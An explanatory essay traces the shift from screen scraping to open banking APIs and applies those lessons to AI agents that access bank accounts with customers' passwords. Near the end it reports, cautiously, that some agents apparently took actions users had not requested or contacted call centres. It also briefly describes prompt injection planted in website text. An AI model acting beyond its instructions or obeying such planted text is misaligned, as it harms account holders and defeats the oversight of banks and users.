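# What the shift from screen scraping to open banking APIs teaches about governing AI agents

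## What replaced apps logging in as their users?

In open banking, a bank shares a customer's account data with other companies, at the customer's request, so that they can build services on it. A budgeting app that shows spending from three banks on one screen depends on it, as does a lender that checks an applicant's income against account records. Open finance is broader and also covers products such as insurance, securities and mortgages. By 2024, some 95 jurisdictions had a policy framework for one or the other, according to *Opening doors to open finance* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues.

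In the early 2000s, before most of the rules existed, customers could see their bank accounts on a website, and companies began to fetch the data by logging in with the customer's username and password and copying what the screen showed. This is usually called screen scraping. It was replaced by the application programming interface (API), which lets one program request defined data or actions from another. Usually, the customer logs in at the bank, and the bank gives the app an access token that grants limited access, so the app never sees the password.

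The shift from scraping to APIs is far from complete. *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2023), a proposal from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that about half of outside access to American accounts ran through APIs and most of the rest through scraping. As recently as 2021, scraping had carried most of the traffic.

A typical connection has four parties. The customer holds the account and wants the service, the bank holds the data, and the app, which regulators call a third party or third-party provider, supplies the service. The app usually reaches the bank through an aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Yodlee that connects many apps to many banks. The United States has more than nine thousand banks and credit unions and perhaps ten thousand third parties. Few app developers want to build and maintain thousands of connections, so most access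 passes through a handful of aggregators. The roles also overlap, since a bank that offers its own budgeting tool becomes a third party whenever it fetches data from a competitor.

### A screen-scraping session

Take a customer who installs a budgeting app. The app needs the last 90 days of transactions from her current account and nothing else.

The app asks which bank she uses and shows her a form for her username and password. The form belongs to the app or its aggregator, though she may not notice that. Once she fills it in, the aggregator's software opens the bank's ordinary website and enters her details. The bank accepts them and starts a session like any other, and the software copies the transactions page. Because the bank designed that page for people to read, the software has to work out which text is a date, which a shop and which an amount, and put them into a format the app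 can use. To keep the budget up to date, the aggregator stores her username and password and logs in repeatedly, often for as long as she has the app.

At least 100 million US consumers had authorised a third party to reach their accounts by 2022, according to the CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), the final version of the 2023 proposal. In 2022, third parties accessed accounts, or tried to, between 50 and 100 billion times by all methods. If 100 million is about right, that is between one and three attempts per person per day, most of them presumably made while the person wasn't using the app.

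The most basic problem with apps logging in as their users is that the bank cannot reliably tell an invited app from a thief. The bank treats the password as evidence that the customer is present, but anyone who has the password can supply it. The bank can look for odd patterns, such as sessions that always log in, open the transaction history and leave, but these show at best that software is at work, not whether the customer invited it. As the industry body Financial Data Exchange (FDX) points out in *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), most of the bot-detection systems that banks now run were not built to make that distinction. A bank that blocks suspicious automation will therefore sometimes block a budgeting app that its customer chose, but tolerating such apps makes it easier for thieves to get in.

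A customer who gives an app her password to share 90 days of one account also gives it access to every other account she holds at that bank, any statements and personal details the website displays, and the ability to move money. The app may well copy only what it needs, but nothing at the bank restricts it to that. When the CFPB announced the final rule, it described scrapers as using passwords to "access data indiscriminately through online banking portals". Not every scraper does this, but the method permits it. If the app won't stop, the customer has to change her password to withdraw permission, which also cuts off any other app that was using it.

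Screen scraping also causes problems for the app, because it relies on a web page that somebody else controls. When a bank redesigns its site or adds a step to its login, the scraper may stop working until an engineer rewrites it, and each bank needs a separate fix. A scraper that keeps running can be worse than one that stops if it reads the wrong column and puts bad figures into someone's budget or loan application. Banks also complain that automated logins strain websites they built for people.

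Scraping lasted so long partly because it saves money. In *Open Banking*, a Georgetown University paper, Lux and Zhao (2025) note that it spares a young company the cost of negotiating with banks, maintaining API connections and, in some countries, obtaining accreditation. It also leaves the company free to decide what to collect and how long to keep it. A more defensible reason is that scraping works at almost any bank with a website, including small ones that have never built an API, and doesn't require the bank's consent. Banks have an interest in keeping their customers' data from competitors, and the CFPB acknowledged that some limit sharing to protect their market position. The CFPB also credited widespread scraping with letting open banking grow quickly in the United States. Any replacement had to end password sharing and also keep banks from deciding which apps their customers may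 use, and the second requirement has proved much harder to meet.

### An OAuth connection

The protocol behind most of the newer connections is OAuth, a general standard for letting one service act at another on a user's behalf. It was not made for banks. Before any customer is involved, the company behind the app, or its aggregator, registers with the bank and receives credentials of its own, so that the bank can recognise it later. Stripe's *Screen scraping vs. APIs*, a guide from a payments company that sells bank connections, sets out the rest of the sequence. For the same customer and the same budgeting app it runs like this:

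1. She picks her bank in the app, and the app redirects her to the bank's own login page.
2. She logs in there. Neither the app nor the aggregator sees what she types.
3. The bank shows her what the app is asking for, in this case 90 days of transactions from her current account, and she approves or refuses. The set of data or actions she approves is the scope.
4. The bank issues an access token, a code tied to that permission. It normally has an expiry date.
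5. The app sends the token to the bank's API with a request for transactions. The bank checks that the request falls within the scope and returns the data in a fixed format.

For the daily update, the app repeats only the last step, so she does not have to be there and nobody has to store her password.

API access eases each of the earlier problems. The bank now knows which company is asking and on which customer's behalf, where before it knew only that someone had entered the right password. If the company suffers a breach, the bank can cancel the tokens and the customer keeps her login. Redesigning the bank's website no longer affects the app, because the API's format stays fixed until the bank deliberately changes it. Stripe puts the success rate of API connections as high as 99.9% in some cases. It has a product to sell and gives no matching figure for scraping, so the number is best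 read as an upper bound, but APIs are almost certainly more reliable.

APIs and tokens often arrive together, but a bank can have either without the other. Some banks have offered APIs that still required the customer's password, and others have issued tokens that let a third party into the ordinary website. According to the CFPB, most of the industry regarded both arrangements as stopgaps. Tokens address password sharing, the breadth of access and how the bank knows who is asking, while APIs address breakage and misread pages.

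### The same app under each method

Suppose the customer also has a savings account and a mortgage at the bank, and the website shows five years of records. The table compares what the budgeting app can see and do.

| | With her password | With a token for 90 days of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Data within reach | All three accounts, five years of history, personal details | One account, 90 days |
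| Actions within reach | Whatever the website lets her do, including payments, subject to any extra checks | Reading only |
| What the bank sees | A login by the customer | A request from a named company |
| What keeps the app to its purpose | The company's own restraint | The bank's refusal of anything outside the scope |
| How access ends | She changes her password | The token expires, or she or the bank cancels it |
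| What a thief gets from the company's stored credentials | A working bank login | A token that the bank can switch off |

The password exposes a transaction history about twenty times as long as the app needs. The row on actions probably matters more. A budgeting app doesn't need to make payments, but under scraping it can, because the customer can. Eroglu and colleagues distinguish read access, which lets a service view data, from write access, which lets it change something. Unlike a password, a token can grant one without the other.

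The token's column describes a well-made token, but a scope can only be as fine as the choices the bank offers. FDX, whose standard most North American connections follow, has historically defined scopes by clusters of data. If a bank offers "transactions" as a single block with no time limit, the budgeting app can request all five years and stay within its permission. FDX gives the example of a program that is entitled to a customer's transactions and starts making valid requests for the full history every five minutes, when once a day would do. The token also can't control data the app has already received, so contracts and law have to deal with a company that wants to sell the 90 days to an advertiser.

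OAuth also requires a bank that has built the interface and a company that has accepted the bank's terms, whereas scraping requires only a customer and a website. Large banks could pay to build the interface themselves. Small banks tend to rent their systems from a few suppliers and often report problems with what those suppliers provide, which is one reason some aggregators still scrape where they find no API.

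### Four national routes

Governments differed in how much they required. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, obliged banks to let authorised third parties read payment accounts and start payments from them when the customer asked. It did not specify the technology, and several competing API standards emerged. The United Kingdom also applied PSD2, but its competition authority went further and ordered the nine largest banks to fund and adopt one common API standard, after concluding that retail banking was not competitive enough. Australia created a Consumer Data Right, which lets customers direct a company to share the data it holds about them. The government intended the scheme to cover the whole economy and started with banking. Energy followed in 2022, and the government then paused the extension to telecommunications. The United States long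 had no scheme and relied on private agreements between banks, aggregators and apps. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which had gone unused since it passed in 2010. The rule's first compliance date was in April 2026.

That date passed without effect because a federal court had paused the rule. The CFPB's new leadership was also reconsidering it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised, still unpublished proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

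The motives also varied. Colangelo and Khandelwal (2025), in *The many shades of open banking*, trace the European and British schemes to competition policy, the Australian one to a belief that people should control data about themselves, and the American rule mainly to consumer protection. They also find that differences in design do not closely match differences in purpose. One difference that bears directly on software acting for people is that PSD2 covers payments, while the 2024 American rule does not require banks to start a payment at a third party's request.

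### From budgeting apps to AI agents

The budgeting app is an easy case because one company wrote it for one purpose and the data it needs stay the same. An AI agent may share none of these features. FDX defines an AI agent as an application that can take actions, such as calling an API or using a website, and that typically relies on a large language model to work out its next step. The definition covers both a feature inside an app that already has an agreement with the bank and a general-purpose assistant on the customer's own computer, which she directs to the bank's website and asks to sort out her finances. In 2026 agents began logging in with customers' passwords, and several large banks restricted them.

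The alternative to logging in with a customer's password is a sanctioned channel, a route that a company provides or accepts for outside software to act for its customers under stated rules. Examples include an OAuth connection to a bank's API and an agreement by a bank to admit a known company's software to its ordinary website. Scraping without the bank's agreement doesn't count, even when the customer has freely consented. The definition leaves open whether the bank should have agreed, because a channel can have clear rules and still be too narrow or too expensive for anyone to use.

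FDX's *AI and Open Finance*, a July 2026 presentation, recommends responding to scraping by agents by making the governed route work better than the password for both customers and developers. North America already has much of that route for reading data. It has very little for acting, because most banks there have built no write access for third parties outside special partnerships. An agent that can see a bill through the API but cannot pay it still has a reason to log in to the website as the customer.

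Open banking took about two decades to work out who may access an account, how the bank identifies them, what the customer has agreed to and who pays when something goes wrong, and several of those answers are still in dispute. They were designed for software with a fixed purpose and a company responsible for it. The question is which of them still hold when the software chooses its own next step, and whether they are useful to an airline, a shop or an email provider as well as a bank.

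## How were apps moved off screen scraping?

Apps stopped screen scraping where the bank offered an interface that worked about as well as its website and it also became harder to rely on customers' passwords. Banks and regulators often did only one of these, which is a large part of why the change has taken so long and is still unfinished.

### Blocking without an alternative

In the autumn of 2015, some of the largest American banks tried restricting the scrapers. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America acknowledged temporarily cutting or slowing the data going to sites such as Mint, a budgeting service with 2.5 million daily users, according to AP's *Banks, At Odds With Personal Finance Sites, Disrupt Service*. Wells Fargo was reportedly doing the same. The press called this "throttling". Business Insider's *Big banks are firing out a warning shot to personal-finance startups* (2015) noted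 that service at Bank of America seemed to have returned by early November. The cut-offs at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo lasted a few days, according to Money's *Big Banks Are Attacking Personal Finance Apps Like Mint*.

The banks blamed server load, claiming that the constant requests from Mint's users forced them to choose between serving aggregators and keeping their own websites running. They also worried about outside companies holding so many of their customers' passwords. Both complaints had substance. A scraper, for example, loads whole pages to extract a few numbers. But Mint also competed with the banks. Some of them had their own aggregating partners, as Money pointed out, and a few admitted to AP that they had failed to give customers good financial tools. *If banks fear screen scraping why are they fighting the alternative*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objected that the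 same banks were resisting APIs, which would have eased both problems.

Scraping continued after the cut-offs, but app makers had learned that their access depended on the bank's tolerance. JPMorgan soon used this dependence more deliberately. In November 2015 it told a few hundred thousand customers who used desktop programs such as Quicken and QuickBooks that they would lose the connection unless they signed in at the bank's website and followed some instructions by 15 February 2016 (Rudegeair, 2015, *J.P. Morgan May Unplug Some Customers’ Access to Account Data*). In January 2017 the bank and Intuit, which owned Mint, agreed that Intuit would fetch data through an API instead of with stored passwords. Other large banks and aggregators signed similar deals, one pair at a time.

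A later episode had a better security justification but ended in much the same way. In October 2019, criminals were using aggregation sites to look through people's bank accounts and then drain them. NCR, which ran an online banking platform for hundreds of financial institutions, responded by blocking Mint and QuickBooks Online. By 3 November it had lifted the block, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). The case also shows how much depends on small banks' suppliers, since NCR's decision cut off customers at hundreds of institutions, most of which presumably had no API to offer instead.

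### Europe's duty to match the website

The European Union instead began by requiring banks to give apps a way to access customers' accounts. PSD2 set out this duty, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) supplied the technical detail. The regulation was published in March 2018 and applied from 14 September 2019.

Article 31 of the regulation let banks choose between building a dedicated interface for third parties, which in practice meant an API, and letting third parties identify themselves and use the same website or app as customers. The second option gets less attention, but it matters for AI agents because it is a sanctioned channel that doesn't require a company to build a new API. The United Kingdom later removed the choice for most providers. *Article 31 Access interface options*, in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires them to offer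 a dedicated interface for personal accounts, equivalent small-business accounts and credit cards. Small payment and e-money institutions are exempt.

Article 32 also required a bank that built a dedicated interface to offer "at all times the same level of availability and performance" as its own online service, including technical support. The bank had to set targets for the interface at least as strict as those for its website and publish quarterly statistics on both. National supervisors had to monitor and stress-test the interface.

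I think the standard's cleverest feature is that it is relative, because a bank can't lower it without giving its own customers a worse website.

It is also hard to check. As late as 2025, someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how supervisors were supposed to monitor and stress-test the interfaces.

Article 33, in the chapter *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, lets apps fall back on screen scraping when a bank's interface fails. A budgeting app, for example, may presume an outage once five consecutive requests for a customer's transactions go unanswered within 30 seconds. It may then use the bank's customer website until the interface recovers. The bank must be able to identify the app, and the app may take only the data its service needs. The app must also tell the bank it is using the website, log the data it accesses, and give its national supervisor the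 logs and a justification on request.

Banks disliked having to keep this second route open, and the regulation let them earn their way out of it. A supervisor had to exempt a bank whose interface met four conditions:

- It complied with everything in Article 32.
- The bank had designed and tested it to the satisfaction of the third parties using it.
- Third parties had used it widely for at least three months.
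- The bank had fixed any problems without undue delay.

The exemption clause was one of several amendments that were not in the EBA's own draft, according to its *Final report on guidelines on the exemption to the fall back*. The clause gave banks a reason beyond avoiding a penalty to build a good interface, because an exempt bank could close its website to third parties. The Belgian bank Crelan got its exemption on 10 September 2019, four days before the standards applied, and from that date third parties must use only the API, according to Crelan's *Dedicated interface*.

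Supervisors must revoke an exemption if the bank breaches Article 32, or leaves problems unresolved, for more than two consecutive weeks. The bank then has up to two months to set up the fallback. An app could therefore spend more than ten weeks with a bad interface and no other lawful access, even if the supervisor acted at once. A service that people check every day would probably lose its users in that time.

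### How banks made the API worse than scraping

An interface could be available all day and still be unpleasant to use, so Article 32 also prohibited "obstacles". Its examples included demanding extra registrations from third parties and checking again whether the customer had consented. Banks and third parties disagreed about what else counted, and in June 2020 the EBA published an opinion to settle the question.

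The practices at issue were mostly small. A customer who could open her bank's own app with a fingerprint might have to type a password and a code when she came from a budgeting app. Some banks made customers type their full account number, which the bank already knew, and some made them authenticate twice for a single payment. The EBA treated practices like these as obstacles, with some exceptions for security. It did not object to banks redirecting customers to their login page, but it did object when banks made that route more laborious than logging in directly.

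A bank can defend almost any one of these steps as a precaution, but together they add friction that scraping didn't have. People give up halfway, and the third party loses customers without the bank refusing anything.

The opinion did not remove the obstacles, so in February 2021 the EBA issued *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on supervisory actions* (2021) to get national supervisors to make banks remove them. The Paypers' *EBA opinion on regulations to ensure PSD2 accounts ease of access* (2021) noted that the practices were already unlawful. The problem, almost a year and a half after the standards began to apply, was therefore enforcement. Most banks had an interface by then, but the law had been much less successful in making them want anyone to use it.

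### A delivery body in Britain and a proposed ban in Australia

Britain also had an organisation to make the rules work. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's 2017 order, the nine largest banks set up the Open Banking Implementation Entity, now Open Banking Limited. It wrote the common standard and oversaw its introduction from January 2018. It also publishes statistics on how the banks' APIs perform, so people can at least see which banks have unreliable interfaces.

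Britain had about 13.3 million active open banking users by March 2025, according to *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025), an FCA research note that summarises work by two consultancies. An active user is someone who used a data connection that month or made at least one open banking payment. The note puts British adoption above that of many comparable European markets. Those markets had the same directive, so the common standard and the delivery body are plausible reasons for the gap, though the comparison can't separate their effects from those of other differences between the markets.

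Murray and Buckenham also report that many banks have no direct financial incentive to support open banking and treat it as a compliance obligation. This helps to explain the European obstacles, because a bank that gains nothing from an interface will tend to build only the minimum the rules require.

However, adoption figures are weak evidence of why firms changed method. Large numbers of Americans had connected their accounts by 2022, when no mandate was in force and scraping was common. The CFPB observed that American usage far exceeded the published figures from some other countries' schemes, even per person. The British and European rules changed how people connected their accounts.

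Australia considered the most direct approach, a ban. In 2022 an independent review of its Consumer Data Right recommended banning screen scraping where the scheme offered a viable alternative, and the Treasury consulted on the idea in 2023. The difficult part was the requirement for a viable alternative. Lenders used scraping to check applicants' income and spending, and many businesses considered the scheme too expensive to join or too limited for their purposes. By the end of 2024 the government had not introduced a ban. Doing so would have removed a service that worked, though badly, before its users agreed that they had a replacement.

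### The American rule that never took effect

American banks and aggregators continued to use private agreements, and in 2018 they founded FDX to give those agreements a common technical standard. In testimony to Congress, Carpenter (2021) predicted that with broad adoption of the FDX API, scraping "will eventually come to an end".

By 2024, the CFPB had found that nearly everyone agreed something safer should replace scraping, but each connection still depended on a bank choosing to build an interface and agreeing terms with the companies that wanted to use it. Banks had reasons to share little data and third parties had reasons to collect too much, which led to a stalemate. This benefited the large aggregators, which already had connections that would be hard for a newcomer to reproduce.

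The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Section 1033 rule tried to break the stalemate by requiring banks to provide a "developer interface". The interface had to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly in each calendar month, and banks could not unreasonably limit how often authorised third parties requested data. At 99.5%, an app that updates once a day would fail to update about twice a year. The rule did not ban scraping, but banks could not comply by allowing third parties to scrape. The smallest banks were exempt. Compliance dates ran from April 2026 to April 2030, depending on the institution.

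The American threshold is easier to verify than the European one because anyone with the logs can calculate whether an interface meets it. But it covers only requests that the interface is meant to handle, so an interface can meet it every month and still lack something customers can do on the website.

The courts paused the rule before the first of those dates, so the American case shows roughly how far the change could go without an enforceable duty. In April 2026, FDX (2026) reported that more than 114 million customer accounts were connected through APIs that follow its standard, and that most North American data-sharing connections used such APIs. These figures show a clear move toward APIs, although FDX has an interest in the account total. That total counts accounts, not people or requests, so it can't be compared with the CFPB's 100 million consumers to calculate a share.

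In 2024, the American Bankers Association, a trade group then arguing for changes to the CFPB's proposal, described screen scraping as "still regrettably common" (ABA, 2024).

In June 2026 Alkami, which supplies online banking systems to banks and credit unions, was only just moving its connection with Yodlee from scraping to an API, more than a decade after the throttling of Mint. *Alkami integrates Yodlee via FDX API to cut scraping* (Bacudo, 2026) mentions repeated login failures and support problems as long-standing complaints about scraping. Encouragingly, Alkami built the connection into its platform, so its client banks don't each have to build one.

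### Which pressure did the work?

The case for bans is the weakest. Australia did not adopt one, and the EU restricted scraping only while also requiring an alternative. A ban might help move the last users off scraping once a good interface exists, but none of these countries offers a clean test of that.

Blocking helped move apps off screen scraping when banks combined it with an offer, as in JPMorgan's notice and its later deal with Intuit. Blocking alone, as in 2015, angered customers and was quickly reversed. Ordinary security improvements had a similar effect to blocking with an offer, without an announced block. Wells Fargo added two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password, around the time of the 2015 disputes, and the European regulation required strong customer authentication across the EU. Both measures make a stored password less useful to a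 scraper, whatever the bank's motive.

Mandates reliably got banks to build interfaces but didn't ensure that the interfaces were good. The American experience is weak evidence that mandates were unnecessary, because American banks were under regulatory pressure too. The CFPB asked for information about data access in 2016, began formal rulemaking in 2020 and published its proposal in 2023. Any large bank planning its systems in those years had to consider that it might be required to provide access. It is hard to say how much of the shift came from that expectation and how much from the banks' own wish to get rid of passwords.

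The quality of the API seems to have mattered most to the apps. A developer who spends every week repairing scrapers will switch to a more reliable connection if it supplies the same data. Where a bank's API was worse than its website, because it lacked data or added steps, apps still had a reason to use customers' passwords. Most likely, quality determined whether apps were willing to move, while mandates and blocking determined whether banks and apps did the work needed to make the move possible. The European fallback linked the mandate to quality by making a bad API a problem for the bank as well as the app.

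### A performance duty for agents

API quality is harder to define for AI agents. The developer of a budgeting app can find out in advance whether the API supplies what the app needs, but an agent's needs change with the task. FDX gives the example of an assistant with permission to read a customer's current-account transactions for budgeting. If she asks it whether she is paying too much for insurance, it needs her full account history, including policy payments outside its scope. Under the usual model, that would require a new registration and a new consent, even though all the data is already on the website. FDX warns that if the API cannot accommodate such changes, agents may go back to logging in with passwords.

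The API in that example has had no outage. It could answer every request in a fraction of a second and meet the American threshold, and the agent would still have a reason to stop using it. A useful performance duty for an agent channel would therefore have to count completed tasks as well as answered requests. For example, test agents could attempt customers' most common website tasks through the channel each quarter, with the results published beside the website's own. Some tasks should remain unavailable to agents, but the company would have to list them and explain why.

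The table sets out how the open banking rules might translate. The right-hand column is a proposal, and no regulator has adopted it.

| | Open banking rule | Possible version for an agent channel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | EU: match the customer website. US: answer 99.5% of requests properly | Complete common tasks about as reliably as a customer can on the website |
| Evidence of failure | EU: five consecutive requests unanswered within 30 seconds | The same for outages, and failed test tasks for missing functions |
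| Conduct during fallback | Identify itself, take only what the service needs, keep logs, inform the bank | The same, with the customer approving any payment herself |
| Reward for a good channel | Exemption from keeping the fallback | The company may turn agents away from its website |
| Loss of the reward | More than two weeks of non-compliance | A similar period, with a faster route back to the website |

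The row on payments departs from the European model, which let third parties start payments through the fallback too. Suppose an agent sends a payment instruction through the API and gets no reply. It can't tell whether the bank made the payment. If it then logs in to the website and tries again, the customer may pay twice. A conventional payment app can have a fixed procedure for this, but an agent that chooses its own next step might improvise. An agent reading the website's text could also encounter instructions planted to mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. Reading a balance through the fallback seems tolerable under these conditions, but moving money that way probably requires the customer to be present.

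Agents could also trigger the fallback by accident. Banks complained in 2015 about the volume of requests, and an agent that retries a slow request every few seconds can help cause the outage that entitles it to use the fallback. The channel would need a published rate limit, and only requests within that limit should count as evidence of failure. Someone outside the company would need to check the limit, because the company could otherwise set it low enough to make the channel useless.

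A harder problem is that the European fallback relied on licensed firms. A supervisor could ask them for their logs and punish them for taking too much data. An assistant running on the customer's own computer may have no accountable company behind it. Giving such agents a right to use the website would allow ordinary scraping, restrained only by a promise. It would make more sense to limit the right to registered operators that can produce records, even though this would exclude some agents whose users have done nothing wrong.

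Participants in the webinar that FDX (2026) summarised in July discussed changes that would make the API itself more attractive, including finer-grained permissions, descriptions that language models can interpret more easily and a possible "agent-safe" profile of the FDX standard. One panellist asked what happens to services that aren't ready to build new infrastructure for agents, which could take considerable time and money. The neglected option in Article 31 is a reasonable answer for some of them. A small bank or a shop could admit identified agents to its existing website under stated limits, and build an API later if the traffic justified it.

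Outside banking, though, companies would mostly have to volunteer for this. A fallback right has force because a supervisor can withdraw a bank's exemption, and airlines and shops have no such exemption. Some airlines had already cut off AwardWallet, a service that collected people's frequent-flyer balances, before the banks began throttling Mint. Without a duty to offer a replacement, a company can block the software and provide nothing in its place.

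## Why are AI agents logging in with passwords?

An AI agent needs a customer's password to do much of what she might ask it to do at her bank. Banks have built APIs that let outside software read accounts, but few in North America have built any that let it act on them. An agent with a browser and a login can do whatever the website allows at almost any bank, and nobody has to register anything first.

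Agents also reach accounts in other ways, and one of them is close to ordinary open banking.

### Three roles for an agent

*Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (FDX, 2026) distinguishes three roles an agent can play, based on how it relates to the data, regardless of who operates it.

An agent can use a registered company's API credentials. In FDX's example, a company that categorises expenses uses scripts written by its developers to fetch transactions from a bank's API every night. The company then replaces the scripts with an agent that decides which accounts to query, which dates to cover and how to handle errors. The agent uses the same OAuth credentials, so the bank sees the same caller and still knows which company to hold responsible. But the bank may not know that a language model now makes choices that a developer used to make. If the company also has permission to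 start payments, the agent can make choices about those payments too.

An agent can also manage a customer's consents. Suppose a customer connects a budgeting app to her bank and tells her AI assistant to look after the connection. The assistant renews the consent whenever it expires. When the app later asks to see her investment accounts for a new tax feature, the assistant decides whether to agree, perhaps without asking her. It controls which companies can read her transactions, even though it may never read them itself. This may be more a forecast than common practice, since FDX only calls such arrangements plausible.

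Finally, an agent can log in as the customer, which FDX describes as screen scraping for the age of agents. The customer gives the agent her username and password and asks it to "keep track of all my finances". The agent opens the bank's website, finds the account dashboard and reads the transactions off the page.

An agent may switch between these roles within a session. For example, it could read a balance through the API and then pay a bill on the website.

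A bank also learns very little from the word "agent" about who is involved. In its July webinar, FDX described several layers: the product the customer talks to, the software that coordinates the steps, the tools that reach the bank and the underlying language model. Each layer may belong to a different company.

### What the password offers

The clearest attraction of password logins is write access. If a customer of a North American bank wants her assistant to pay the electricity bill or move money into savings, it can do so through the bank's website but usually not through the API, even with her consent. FDX's webinar raised the question of whether agents' attempts to do this will push banks to build a standard channel for it.

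But missing write access can't be the whole explanation. In FDX's own example of a password login, the agent keeps track of someone's finances, which only requires reading data, and many banks already have APIs for that. Convenience probably explains much of the rest, since with a password the company behind the agent doesn't have to register with banks or pay an aggregator.

Language models have also made scraping easier. According to FDX, the difficulty of maintaining scripts and evading banks' blocks used to help limit scraping. An agent can look at a redesigned page and find the transactions much as a person would. Its developer therefore has fewer repairs to make and needs other reasons to move to an API.

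Comparing Europe with North America could help show how much write access matters, because PSD2 requires European banks to accept payments started by authorised third parties. If agents use passwords mainly because they lack write access, they should use them noticeably less often in Europe, whereas the difference should be small if the main reason is convenience.

### Muse and the October restrictions

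On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app or through WhatsApp, and it can send an email, book travel or work towards a longer goal such as setting up a business (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta says it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent runs on a dedicated secure computer, separate from the user's device.

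Just before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a report that Muse would be able to track expenses in users' bank accounts. This doesn't require a password, since an aggregator could supply the data. But a browser that fills in forms can also fill in a bank's login form, if users supply their login details and Meta's rules don't prevent it.

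Several large banks announced restrictions on outside AI agents in mid-October. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarized their position as letting these agents see accounts but not move money on their own. That is roughly right, but the banks' statements differed in ways that matter to customers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) described three of them.

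JPMorgan Chase took the broadest position, saying on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from accessing client accounts. It warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. The ban is temporary but has no end date. The bank is building its own tools to protect customers and won't let outside agents operate within its systems until those are ready.

Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for a payment that an agent authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account. It is also talking to agent providers about how to make sure customers can trace funds that an agent has moved. Of the three banks, it came closest to describing conditions under which an agent might take part in a payment.

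Citi set the clearest rule, which bars third-party agents and assistants from logging in to customer accounts or carrying out transactions within its digital banking platforms. Customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access to their account information. An assistant that gets its data through one of those providers could therefore tell a Citi customer that her bill is due, but she would have to pay it herself.

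Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) also restricted agents in October.

The banks cited security and liability as reasons for the restrictions, though they had also told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits to accounts paying more interest. The restrictions do not fill the gap in write access, so a customer still has no standard way to let an agent act for her, and letting it log in with her password now breaks a rule that the bank has said it will enforce.

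### Agents inside customers' accounts

On 22 October, Axios reported in *Scoop* that large American banks were detecting unvetted third-party AI agents in customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login (Mills, 2026). Most banks' guidelines forbid such access even when the customer wants it. Mills also told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had simply given their login to an agent the bank had not vetted.

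Some of the agents reportedly went further. They contacted banks' call centres, or appeared to take actions that their users had not requested.

That last claim deserves some caution, because it comes from unnamed sources and a bank is badly placed to judge it. A bank can see what an agent does on its website, but not what the customer told the agent to do. Mills reports that many banks can't even work out whether a customer directed an agent's activity. A bank would mostly learn that an agent had exceeded its instructions when the customer complained, and a customer who gave a vague instruction and disliked the result might make the same complaint. The reports are therefore good evidence that agents are accessing accounts, but much weaker evidence of how often they exceed their instructions.

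Morgan Stanley's position shows how loosely people use the word "rogue". Sources told Axios that the bank had begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms, but a spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". These statements can both be true if the bank is blocking agents as a precaution, or if it doesn't count an agent as rogue when a customer invited it.

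Nobody has a reliable count of these logins either. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reported figures from the security vendor Darwinium in which 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. Darwinium has a commercial interest in the problem, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction, which fits what bank executives told Axios. Until banks can identify agents, a rise in detected agents could reflect better detection as well as more agents.

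The dispute then moved to who pays for an agent's mistakes. By late November, large banks were warning customers that they could be financially responsible for these errors (Michelle, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026). In December, California was examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

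### Where agents are welcome

Some smaller American banks, however, have given agents access to accounts. Yang, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, writes that the choice of bank will make a big difference to people who want an agent such as Muse to manage their money or shop for them. If so, small banks are offering these customers something useful that the largest banks currently refuse to provide. They may also be taking on risks that the largest banks have more staff to manage.

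The brokerage Robinhood has a more developed version. Its agentic accounts keep the agent's funds separate from the customer's other money, limit what the agent can do and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The agent gets write access and the customer bears the risk, but a terrible decision by the agent can lose only the money in that account.

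The largest AI companies already have approved channels for reading financial data. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can each connect to a user's financial accounts with her permission. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offers connections through Plaid in 17 European countries. FDX uses ChatGPT as its example of a chatbot whose maker acts as the data recipient and fetches data through a governed API. The AI company takes the place that the budgeting app has in open banking. It is identified by name, is bound by an agreement and holds a token that the bank can cancel.

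An AI company can also receive bank data without connecting to the bank. A budgeting app may fetch transactions under its own agreement and send them, raw or summarised, to an outside model for analysis. The bank has approved the app but may know nothing about the company that runs the model.

FDX found that certain popular tools from some major model providers also refuse to log in to a bank with a customer's password and fetch transactions. This is encouraging because it shows that a provider can restrict password access without waiting for each bank to detect it. But open-source tools will still log in this way, and banks told FDX that the traffic was rising and was harder to detect than scraping from large cloud servers. Refusals by the best-known companies may therefore reduce password logins overall while leaving a larger share of them to tools that no company supervises.

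### Early scrapers and agents compared

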